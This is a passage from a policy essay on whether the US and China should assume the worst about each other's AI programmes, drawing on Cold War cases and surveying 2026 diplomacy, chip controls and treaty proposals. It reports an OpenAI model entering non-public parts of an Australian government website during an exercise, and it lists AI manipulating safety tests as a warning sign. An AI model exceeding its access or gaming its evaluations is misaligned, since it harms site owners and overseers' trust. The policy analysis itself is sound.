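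Nixon's advisers thought that the United States could deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons and gained little from having biological weapons of its own. The exploitation loss was therefore small, which made the trust threshold low enough for the United States to hold back even if it thought the Soviets would probably cheat. The outcome might have been much worse in a war, since Soviet biological weapons could have killed very large numbers of people. Matching the Soviet programme would not have protected those people, but vaccines, medicines and better detection of outbreaks might have, and the treaty permitted all of these.

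Soviet officials also assumed the worst. Ken Alibek, a senior official of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's announcement that the United States would end its biological weapons programme, and assumed that the work had continued in secret. This false assumption was probably not the only reason for the Soviet programme, because ambitious biologists also wanted money for genetic research. Neither side had inspections that could have tested its suspicions about the other.

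The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, and about 14 years passed before a defector exposed the full scale of Soviet cheating. The delay did little strategic harm because a biological weapons programme could not disarm the other side. A similar delay would be disastrous in an AI agreement if a violator could gain a decisive advantage within months.

### Did American planning drive the Soviet build-up?

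The missile gap estimates overstated the Soviet force of 1961, but by October 1972 the Soviet Union had more than 1,500 ICBM launchers, compared with 1,054 for the United States. Critics of worst-case planning see the Soviet build-up as a response to American overreaction, while its defenders see it as proof that the Soviets would have built up anyway.

McNamara gave the best-known version of the first view in his 1967 speech on deterrence. In 1961, he said, the United States had no evidence that the Soviets planned a large missile force, but they had the factories to build one. American planners insured against this possibility and built a larger force than they turned out to need. Soviet planners, equally cautious, then had to respond. McNamara called this the "action-reaction phenomenon". He had just told the same audience that security depends on assuming a worst plausible case, so he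 was describing a danger in his own method. Scientists such as Herbert York, a former head of Pentagon research, and George Rathjens made similar arguments. In his 1986 lecture, McNamara said that one of the myths that fuelled the arms race was that the Soviets would expand their forces as fast as they could whatever the United States did.

Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, reject this account. They consider it obvious that the superpowers influenced each other, but they deny that American programmes were the main cause of Soviet ones and say they found no evidence that American restraint led to Soviet restraint. Many of the former officials they interviewed cited Harold Brown, President Carter's Secretary of Defense, who told Congress in 1979, "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build."

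Their study is also part of a policy dispute, written to answer critics of American nuclear modernisation. Its publisher, the National Institute for Public Policy, generally favours strong nuclear forces, and Trachtenberg had been a senior Pentagon official under President Trump. Many of the people they interviewed had worked on the policies in question. McNamara was not neutral either, since he was explaining his own decisions. The evidence matters more than who presents it, and some of the best evidence in the study does not completely support either side.

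In a 1981 history of the US-Soviet arms competition written for the Pentagon, Ernest May, John Steinbruner and two colleagues found that neither country developed its forces only in direct and immediate reaction to the other. Trachtenberg and colleagues quote this finding, but the same passage also rejects sweeping claims about "inexorable Soviet designs" and describes "complex patterns of mutual influence". A 1995 study for the Pentagon by John Hines and colleagues found that Soviet leaders did respond to American advances in technology, but that the number of weapons they built depended more on the needs of their defence industry, which wanted steady production.

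In *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued that new American weapons usually began with scientists and officers promoting their own ideas, while Soviet leaders tended to order major innovations in response to foreign ones. Pavel Podvig, who studied Soviet documents, concluded in 2008 that the missile build-up of the 1970s never gave the Soviet Union the ability, feared by many Americans, to disarm the United States. His conclusion supports McNamara's belief that the Soviets were not close to a first-strike capability, but it does not show that American restraint would have stopped them from building.

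Brown's remark is partly right. The United States stopped adding ICBMs in 1967, and the Soviets caught up and kept building. If they had only wanted to match the American number, they would have stopped too. But the United States also fitted many of its missiles with several warheads each, and its strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s. A Soviet planner who counted warheads would have seen an American arsenal that was still growing.

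American analysts had meanwhile started to underestimate Soviet forces. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) reported no evidence that the Soviets were trying even to match American numbers of intercontinental weapons. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, estimates in the 1960s tended to be too low because analysts did not realise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice "to match or exceed" American missile deployments. That wording suggests that Soviet leaders were reacting to the United States but also wanted more than parity.

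The most reasonable conclusion is that American forces influenced what the Soviets built and probably how urgently they built it, but that Soviet institutions had their own reasons to keep building. This weakens the argument that assuming the worst creates the race, but does not refute it. With the shared-dangers stakes used earlier, the confidence a state needs is 50 per cent if racing would not provoke the rival, 42 per cent if it would do so half the time, and about 36 per cent if it certainly would.

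### How far the cases apply to AI

These cases are too few to show how often worst-case estimates are wrong, and people remember them because the mistakes were spectacular. A selection made up of Iraq before 1991, the Soviet missiles of the late 1960s, the biological weapons programme and the Soviet atomic bomb would make governments seem far too trusting. Houghton, a historian of atomic intelligence, notes that American intelligence correctly judged the German bomb programme in 1944 but expected the Soviet bomb almost four years later than its actual test in 1949.

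None of these rivals gained a decisive advantage by cheating or racing in secret, either. That is mildly reassuring, but most of the cases are weak evidence about AI, because nuclear deterrence limited what a hidden programme could achieve. The United States survived its mistake about Soviet biological weapons because its nuclear deterrent protected it even when it was wrong. A state facing a rival with superintelligence could count on the same protection only if its deterrent still worked.

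The Allies' fear of a German atomic bomb is a better comparison because nobody had a nuclear deterrent yet. It supports preparing for the worst when the danger is realistic and good information is unavailable. But it is a poor guide to whether rivals at peace should abandon a restraint agreement, since the Allies had no such agreement with Hitler. The Allies also confirmed the state of Germany's bomb project by occupying the country and searching its laboratories, and nobody could check a Chinese or American AI project that way.

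In three of the four cases, good evidence against the fear arrived before much of the harm or expense. The Strasbourg documents came eight months before the first atomic test, McNamara realized the missile gap was false before he had built most of his missiles, and inspectors in Iraq reported before the invasion. Each time the government went ahead. By then, officials had found other reasons to continue or no longer trusted reassuring evidence. A government that starts an AI project as insurance against a rival therefore needs to decide at the outset what evidence would make it slow down and who would have the authority to enforce that decision.

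## What is known about American and Chinese racing in AI

American and Chinese officials in late 2026 can test many of each other's AI models, so they know much more about each other's AI than American officials knew about Soviet forces during the missile gap scare. But excellent models don't show that a country is trying to build superintelligence, or that its efforts depend on what its rival does. Each government therefore has to estimate how capable the other's models are, whether the other's leaders want superintelligence, and whether its own actions would change their course.

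### The measured gap

In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI measured the gap in January 2026, using an index that combines many tests. It found that every frontier model since 2023 had been American, and that Chinese models had taken seven months on average to match each new level, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

The gap can look very different when measured in test scores. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2025) found that the American lead on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, shrank from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later. By then the best models were close to the maximum score, so the exam could no longer show much difference between them. A delay in months is more useful for judging the danger, since breakout time is also measured in months. Seven months is slightly more than the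 six-month head start that, in an earlier example, grew to two years of ordinary progress once AI did most of the leader's research.

These measurements cover only models that outsiders can use. Suppose the best public Chinese model is seven months behind the best public American one, American companies hold new models for four months before release, and Chinese companies hold theirs for one. The true gap is then 7 + 4 − 1 = 10 months. If a Chinese laboratory had secretly held its model for ten months instead, the true gap would be 7 + 4 − 10 = 1 month, but the public test results would be the same.

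A secret Chinese project would still need chips. According to AsiaOne, Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese chips were "probably many years behind", though he was defending his government's chip policy and had a reason to make it sound effective. The most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, a tier below the company's best. Chinese companies could also rent computing power in data centres abroad, which the Commerce Department moved to restrict on 16 November. If Bessent is even roughly right, a secret project would have to overtake the Americans with much worse equipment.

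### Copying from American models

Chinese companies may owe part of their progress to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial" scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, 2026). Twelve days later, senior American and Chinese officials met in New York to discuss AI safety. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) lists accusations of AI theft among the strains on those talks.

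Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people who knew the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much it helped, because the companies that used it have little reason to say.

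If the American official is right that China keeps up by copying, the small gap is less alarming than it looks, and the case for assuming the worst is weaker. A company that learns mainly from its rival's models will find it hard to overtake that rival, and will fall behind if the rival stops selling access. But the reassurance is limited, because a company can use a distilled model as the starting point for its own research.

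### What China's leaders seem to want

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The main Chinese policy documents mostly support this conclusion. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its plan for "AI Plus", a campaign to spread AI through science, industry, public services and government. The plan aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. It sets no target for AGI or superintelligence. At a study session on AI in April 2025, Xi Jinping told members of the Communist Party's Politburo to emphasise self-reliance and practical applications.

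Other documents suggest the opposite. The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) says that China should lead the world in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Some translate this as "artificial general intelligence" and others as "general-purpose AI", which could mean something as modest as a chatbot. An American official who always chose the more alarming translation would be assuming the worst without noticing it.

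The most explicit Chinese statements about superintelligence come from companies. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has also said that AGI is his company's goal. The Chinese government has a great deal of power over such companies and could turn their work into a national project. But it also tolerates ambitions it does not share, and treating Wu's speech as Chinese policy would be like treating Sam Altman's speeches as American policy.

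The strongest evidence against a Chinese sprint to superintelligence may be how few H200 chips China has ordered. Bessent reported a "paucity of orders" and said that China was trying to build its own chips instead. A government that wanted superintelligence as soon as possible would probably take every good chip it could get. Suppose an American analyst initially sees a 30 per cent chance that China's leaders are in such a hurry. The analyst thinks the probability of orders this low would be 30 per cent if they were, and 70 per cent if they were not. The analyst's estimate should then fall from 30 per cent to about 16 per cent.

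One other explanation for the low orders is that the American terms were unattractive. The Next Web reported in May 2026 that Nvidia could sell China at most half as many H200s as it sold in the United States, an American laboratory had to check every shipment, buyers had to promise not to put the chips to military use, and a quarter of the revenue went through the United States. Another is that Chinese leaders may expect a long race and want chips that Washington cannot cut off. The low orders are therefore better evidence against a plan to reach superintelligence within a year or two than against a plan to reach it eventually.

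The word "yet" in the judgement by Rendall and colleagues also matters. They think that policymakers who have seen no concrete evidence of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. If so, China's leaders could change their minds quickly once an American laboratory produced such evidence. An American government might reasonably be fairly confident that China is not racing to superintelligence today, but much less confident about how China would behave in the last year before somebody built it.

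### How American policy looks from Beijing

A Chinese analyst can more easily find evidence that the United States is racing. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race", describes "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, which his order described as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying in September 2026 that the United States was "leading China, and all others". The leading American companies also say openly that they want to build superintelligence, and they have more of the best chips than anyone else.

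This evidence also has weaknesses. The Genesis Mission is about scientific discovery and doesn't order anyone to build superintelligence. Politicians often use "race" for ordinary commercial competition, and when Trump talks about dominance in his speeches, he can mean selling the most chips. The United States also has no publicly known government project to build superintelligence first, although an advisory commission recommended one to Congress in 2024. Even so, the public evidence comes closer to supporting a worst-case estimate of American intentions than of Chinese ones.

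Some of the best evidence against a race comes from American companies. In September 2026, Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown of AI development at Anthropic. Sam Altman scaled back development at OpenAI and wrote, "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." But ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create "significant national security risk". His position is typical of a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer mutual restraint but worries that the other won't hold back.

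Beijing would have learned fairly little from the slowdowns. A company can announce that it is slowing down without giving outsiders any way to check, and it can speed up again without asking anyone. The companies also could not speak for their government. Trump, speaking to reporters in Ireland that month, again stressed winning and played down the need to go slower. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that some of the people building American AI were frightened by it, but that their president still intended to win.

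### Moves and responses over chips

The two governments clearly respond to each other on trade. On 2 December 2024 the United States tightened its controls on chipmaking tools and on the fast memory that AI chips need. The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China restricted exports of several rare earths, metals needed for powerful magnets. In September 2025 the United States extended its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. Within two weeks China announced much wider rare-earth controls, including case-by-case review of sales for making advanced chips and for AI with potential military uses.

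It is fairly easy to show that the two governments were reacting to each other, because the responses came within days, one applied only to the United States, and both sides later traded concessions. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea in the autumn of 2025, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) said that China would "effectively eliminate" its rare-earth controls and end its retaliation against American chip companies. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford University, describes a smaller concession, in which China suspended the controls until November 2026. It also notes that the United States eased its own controls on some AI chips, including the H200. So the two governments have responded to each other by loosening restrictions as well as by tightening them.

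China's drive to make its own chips is harder to explain as a response, because it began years before the United States imposed broad controls on AI chips in October 2022. The Chinese government set up a large national fund for the chip industry in 2014. Its 2015 industrial plan, *Made in China 2025*, aimed for 70 per cent self-sufficiency in core components and materials within ten years.

American export controls probably made China's effort to build its own chip industry more urgent. Before 2022, a Chinese AI company had little reason to buy a domestic chip that was slower and harder to program than Nvidia's. Afterwards, it could not be sure of getting Nvidia's best chips at any price. Nvidia designed weaker chips that complied with the rules, but Washington blocked those too in October 2023. Two years later, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for "extraordinary measures" to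 achieve breakthroughs in key technologies, listing integrated circuits first. But Chinese leaders had wanted their own chip industry all along, and we can't know how much more slowly it would have grown without the controls.

The weak demand for the H200 partly tests whether American controls were the only reason for Chinese self-sufficiency. If they were, Chinese buyers should have returned when Washington reopened sales, but by Bessent's account few did. Either China wanted independence for its own reasons or it had learned not to rely on a supplier that might cut it off again. The restrictions that followed on 16 November 2026 would have confirmed that fear. If the second explanation is right, a government cannot undo the effect of a hostile move just by reversing it, because the rival knows it could happen again.

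American policy responds to Chinese progress too. When DeepSeek released a surprisingly capable model in January 2025, Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. Officials then cited Chinese competition as a reason to remove domestic regulations. This resembles a loop in which each side's efforts confirm the other's fears. But American companies were already spending enormous sums to compete with one another, and would probably have continued without DeepSeek.

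These trade episodes suggest that Chinese leaders watch American policy closely and respond to moves they can see. The episodes don't show that American restraint on superintelligence would lead to Chinese restraint, or that an American sprint would start a Chinese one. Export controls are public, so the other government knows about them within hours, but it can't respond to a secret AI project until a spy or a satellite finds evidence of it. Chip controls may also make China more determined to race while leaving it less able to.

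### The summit and the new dialogue

AI safety became part of the American and Chinese presidents' talks only gradually in 2026. After their first meeting of the year, in Beijing in May, The Next Web reported that the two governments were considering regular talks on AI risk but had no schedule or signed text. The summit produced a board to manage trade, but the Council on Foreign Relations observed that the board did not seem to cover AI, advanced chips or export controls. By July the plan for AI talks was firmer. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials valued such talks partly because they would reveal China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably hoped to learn the same things about the United States.

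The proposal for an incident channel took shape in New York on 20 September, when Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". Xi then made a state visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September with agreement on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel through which each government could alert the other to AI incidents. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on communication between their armed forces in a crisis, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

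The American and Chinese governments announced their AI dialogue in slightly different terms, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a report on ChinaTechNews.com. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026". The Chinese State Council called it an "AI Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place "in November 2026". The different names do little harm while the two sides are only talking, but they would cause serious trouble in a restraint agreement, because a ban on developing "super intelligence" could be read as covering either a few future systems or the whole AI industry.

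The incident channel was equally vague. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report. In mid-November, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November...* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the governments had still not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

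An accident of this kind has already happened between friendly countries. During an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. If the website had been Chinese, officials in Beijing might well have suspected American spies. A quick message through the incident channel could have calmed them if they believed it, but a government committed to assuming the worst would treat the message as a cover story.

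Bessent explained the American aims in a speech in New York in November. The dialogue would let the two sides compare how they test advanced models before release, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, quotes him in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) as saying that the countries should show how major powers can combine competition with responsible leadership. Knowing how a rival tests its models could help a government judge how careful that rival is, though the government still wouldn't know what the rival had chosen not to test in front of others.

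China was willing to talk with the United States but did not want the dialogue to replace wider institutions. Its foreign ministry said on 28 September that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). The ministry also objects to American coalitions. Asked about an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States signed with nine other countries in November, its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said that nobody should divide the field by ideology or form closed and exclusive "small circles" (曾, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, 2026).

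As of 5 December, there was no clear public record that the dialogue had met in November as planned, and no known result. On 8 October, a reporter asked Mao when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. She suggested asking the department responsible, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*, a bulletin on a Chinese financial news site. On 17 November, the governments still had not announced a date.

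The presidents discussed AI when they met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent first said their promise to keep humans involved in military uses of AI covered "any military decisions", then said it ruled out autonomy for "major military actions". The second description would not rule out autonomy for smaller actions. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

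The two presidents disagreed publicly about limits on AI itself. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation, while Xi called for the two countries to work together on security risks and keep AI under human control. Xi sounds more willing to accept restraint, but a country that is behind gives up less by asking the leading country to be careful. His words would be much stronger evidence of that willingness if he offered to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres. Trump's position would be less alarming if he made the same offer for American ones.

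Chips remained the hardest subject. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes the consultant George Chen, who thought the two sides might build trust by starting with something easier, such as farm trade. That trust may not carry over to AI. If a country secretly breaks a promise to buy soybeans, the breach soon shows up in the trade figures, and the loss to American farmers is small enough to survive. The presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

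## Guarding against a cheating rival without racing

Neither the American-Chinese dialogue nor the incident channel would protect either country from a rival that raced in secret. A government that takes this danger seriously may still be able to hold back if it has other protection. That protection should reduce how much the country would lose by holding back while its rival cheated, and leave it enough time to respond before the cheating gave the rival a decisive advantage. It should also not look like racing, because that might frighten the rival into cheating.

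### How much time a state needs

Sytsma reports on six runs of a crisis game in which players learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Their recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had.

Time matters just as much under a restraint agreement. Suppose a violation takes 12 months to become decisive, and the honest state needs 4 months to detect it and another 6 to catch up. The table compares this with a case in which the violation becomes decisive in only 6 months. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

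| Event | If breakout takes 12 months | If breakout takes 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| The rival starts to cheat | Month 0 | Month 0 |
| The honest state finds out | Month 4 | Month 4 |
| The honest state can catch up | Month 10 | Month 10 |
| The violation becomes decisive unless the honest state has caught up | Month 12 | Month 6 |

Restraint can survive a cheating rival if breakout takes 12 months, because the honest state catches up with two months to spare, but not if breakout takes six. Better detection would hardly help then, since a state that discovered the cheating on the first day would still need all six months to catch up. Comparing response time with breakout time is the old test of whether officials can detect a militarily significant violation in time. A state that can pass this test also needs less trust in its rival.

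Leaders could easily spend the two spare months arguing about whether the evidence was good enough. The average breakout time can also be misleading. If breakout is equally likely to take any time between 6 and 18 months, the average is 12 months, but there is a one in three chance that it takes less than the 10 months the honest state needs.

A safeguard can slow the cheat down, expose it sooner or speed up the response.

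### Making a rival's lead less dangerous

A state can also prepare to survive a rival's lead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend this for the United States in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. They want to make the American AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter an adversary whose AI is quickly making its forces more dangerous. They do not intend the strategy to win the race or slow it. A country could prepare for the worst in this way with or without a restraint agreement.

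*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by another RAND researcher, Mazarr, develops a similar idea in more detail. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch Chinese progress closely and invest enough not to fall far behind. The most important part of his plan is resilience. The country would protect its infrastructure, practise working through disruptions, and harden, hide and disperse its AI facilities. Mazarr compares this to a secure second strike, because an attacker could not expect to escape retaliation.

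Resilience reduces the exploitation loss directly, and much of it works before anyone discovers the cheating. A hospital that can treat patients without its computers has some protection from a cyberattack on the day it happens. But how much resilience lowers the trust threshold depends on the stakes. With the decisive-loss stakes used earlier, removing three quarters of the exploitation loss would lower the threshold only from 98 to 93 per cent, because a needless race does so little harm by comparison. With the shared-dangers stakes, it would fall from 50 to 20 per cent. Resilience therefore lowers the threshold most for a government that already sees good reasons not to race.

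Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, and many of its advantages to take years to become useful. Defenders could keep up with progress that gradual. They would have much more trouble if an intelligence explosion took a few months, which is also when a decisive advantage is most likely. So his plan works best if progress is slow, the scenario that least worries supporters of worst-case planning.

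Whether a rival would mistake resilience for racing depends on what the state protects. Stronger power grids and better-prepared hospitals would probably alarm nobody. But hidden and dispersed data centres look just like a secret AI project, and a rival could easily interpret "not falling behind" as racing. A government can avoid much of this problem by protecting hospitals, electricity and nuclear command systems first, and leaving its AI chips where inspectors can count them.

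### Threatening to sabotage the rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect any bid for AI dominance to provoke preventive sabotage, and they rely on that threat to deter such bids. A state might first covertly sabotage a rival's training runs and, if that failed, physically attack its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Nuclear retaliation would follow an attack, whereas sabotage has to stop an AI project before it succeeds. They prefer this approach to a voluntary halt, which they fear would produce toothless treaties.

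Sabotage could make restraint possible even when breakout takes only six months. Suppose the honest state discovers the cheating in month 4 and its sabotage delays the rival by six months. The rival would then gain a decisive advantage in month 12 instead of month 6, but the honest state would have caught up by month 10. If the threat of sabotage alone deters the rival from cheating, the honest state avoids the exploitation loss entirely.

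But a state can only sabotage work it can detect. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that chips and data centres are much easier to watch than new algorithms, which may matter just as much. DeepSeek's January 2025 model surprised senior American policymakers, although the United States had been following Chinese AI for years. Many separate laboratories are harder to watch than one. Spying can also make matters worse, because a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its work too.

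Poor intelligence also produces false alarms. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in any year that a rival is close to a decisive advantage. Intelligence agencies have a 90 per cent chance of noticing if it is, and a 10 per cent chance of raising the alarm if it is not. In 100 years they would give four or five correct warnings and nine or ten false ones. A government that attacked after every warning would be wrong about two-thirds of the time.

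It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's review of the arguments for and against sabotage, notes that no single event in AI development is as unmistakable as a nuclear strike. A state could make its training runs a little larger each time, so that no single step seemed worth a war. But Delaney also points out that an unclear threshold can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it is still more careful than it would be if it knew that nobody would shoot. This uncertainty does much less to restrain a state that thinks its project is well hidden.

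Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible, because he thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Delaney replies that computing power is currently concentrated in sites that are relatively easy to sabotage. Both may be right, because damaging a few of the largest data centres could delay a project, but ending it might require destroying nearly all of them.

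Delaney estimates how likely the threat of sabotage is to work against an American project. He puts the chance that China would expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence at 70 per cent. If it did, he sees a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay the project by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Together, these give the threat about a 25 per cent chance of working. But the same figures imply a 17 per cent chance that China would attack effectively and the United States would not back down. For every three successes, there would be two confrontations between nuclear powers with no obvious end. These are one researcher's rough guesses, but they suggest that relying on sabotage alone is very dangerous.

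Sabotage might also become routine, as it does in the simplest version of Root's model, even though both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated.

A government that prepares for sabotage is unlikely to look to its rival as if it is racing, but it may look as if it is preparing for war. The rival could respond by moving its data centres underground or dividing its training among many sites, which would make its progress even harder to observe. Mazarr and two colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Delaney suggests that people who favour deterrence by sabotage should want data centres in remote places, without the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is happening and attack without killing many people. Mazarr wants the United States to harden and hide the same facilities, and a government cannot fully do both.

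### A treaty that makes breakout slower

The most detailed plan for an agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for a model that was near the frontier in 2025. People could keep using existing AI. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility under constant monitoring.

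Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and the factories that make them, after which a state that wanted to cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided to keep the chips because existing AI is useful, and they accept that this makes breakout faster. By their figures, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the training limit, but a data centre with 100,000 could pass it in less than three hours. Passing the limit falls far short of gaining a decisive advantage, but annual inspections would be too infrequent to be useful at a site that size.

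Several parts of the draft aim to keep breakout slow. The council that governs the agreement could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that no country could build up a large surplus and then leave. The draft also bans research into better ways of training general AI. Without that ban, a secret project could eventually become too small to find. Developers have needed about a third as much computation each year as the year before to reach the same level of capability. At that rate, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 after four years. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure whether agencies could find one with 1,000.

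The deadlines for settling disputes are short. A state that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the council orders an inspection of a suspicious site, the state must let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the council's first members would be the United States and China, and it could order such an inspection only if both agreed, so either country could veto an inspection of its own secret project. A veto would be strong evidence of cheating, but the other country would still have to decide how to respond.

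As a last resort, the draft lets states respond with "protective actions", which include cyberattacks and military strikes on AI facilities. It therefore depends partly on the same threat as *Superintelligence Strategy*. A treaty would make the threat more credible by defining violations numerically and gathering most of the chips at known sites. Other members would also promise not to retaliate against a justified attack, but a nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise after missiles have hit its data centres.

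If a state develops AI beyond the limits without permission, one clause requires the other members to assume the worst about its intentions and presume that it is trying to build superintelligence. This is a much better rule than presuming that every rival is cheating, because a state can avoid the presumption by complying. Members must also find a violation before drawing any conclusion about its purpose.

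The draft does less to reduce the exploitation loss. If a secret project succeeded, the states that had complied would have given up years of research and might need much longer than six months to catch up. Scher and colleagues plan to stop a cheater rather than catch up with it. They think stronger defences are worthwhile but not enough, because some AI-assisted attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, may be cheap and almost impossible to defend against.

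A state that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues recognise that a determined state might not comply, and mention that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They suggest that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's chips. Such switches would slow breakout a great deal, but each government would have to worry that the other might use them first.

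Once the treaty was working, neither side could easily mistake the other's compliance for racing, but getting to that point is the difficult part. Scher and colleagues imagine six stages, beginning with joint declarations and limited information about chips. The two countries would then set up secure communications, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important systems and announce large training runs in advance. They would negotiate limits and test inspections in the third stage and put the full agreement into force only in the fourth. The dialogue and incident channel of 2026 have barely begun this process. Until the fourth stage, both countries could keep racing, and neither would have much protection from the other.

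Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the political will for their treaty. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) also thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but saw a chance of narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

### Agreeing when to brake

Shlomit Wagman (2026), who once led Israel's anti-money-laundering agency, proposes a narrower agreement in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. Wagman argues that the two countries should agree on warning signs and on what each must slow or stop when the signs appear, rather than try to negotiate how fast AI may advance. Possible signs include a rapid rise in the amount of AI research that AI does by itself, more skilful attempts to manipulate safety tests and unusual jumps in chip use. The two governments would not have to trust each other or agree about censorship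 or military AI, as long as neither wanted to lose control of its own systems.

The choice of warning signs determines how much time a state has to respond to cheating. Suppose both countries are 24 months from a decisive advantage at full speed, and an honest state needs 10 months to detect a cheat and catch up. Both must then brake by month 14. If the warning signs do not appear until month 18, a state that ignores them needs only six more months to gain a decisive advantage, and its rival will respond too late. Wagman also insists on braking before AI becomes dangerous, but the evidence of danger is weakest at that stage, so a reluctant government can dispute it most easily.

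Some of the signs are visible only from inside an AI company. Wagman thinks that independent evaluators working in the laboratories, as Dario Amodei has proposed, could help, but notes that this would not let Washington check whether Beijing is complying, or Beijing check on Washington. The aim of verification is to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences severe enough, that complying is the better choice. Wagman does not expect verification to be perfect.

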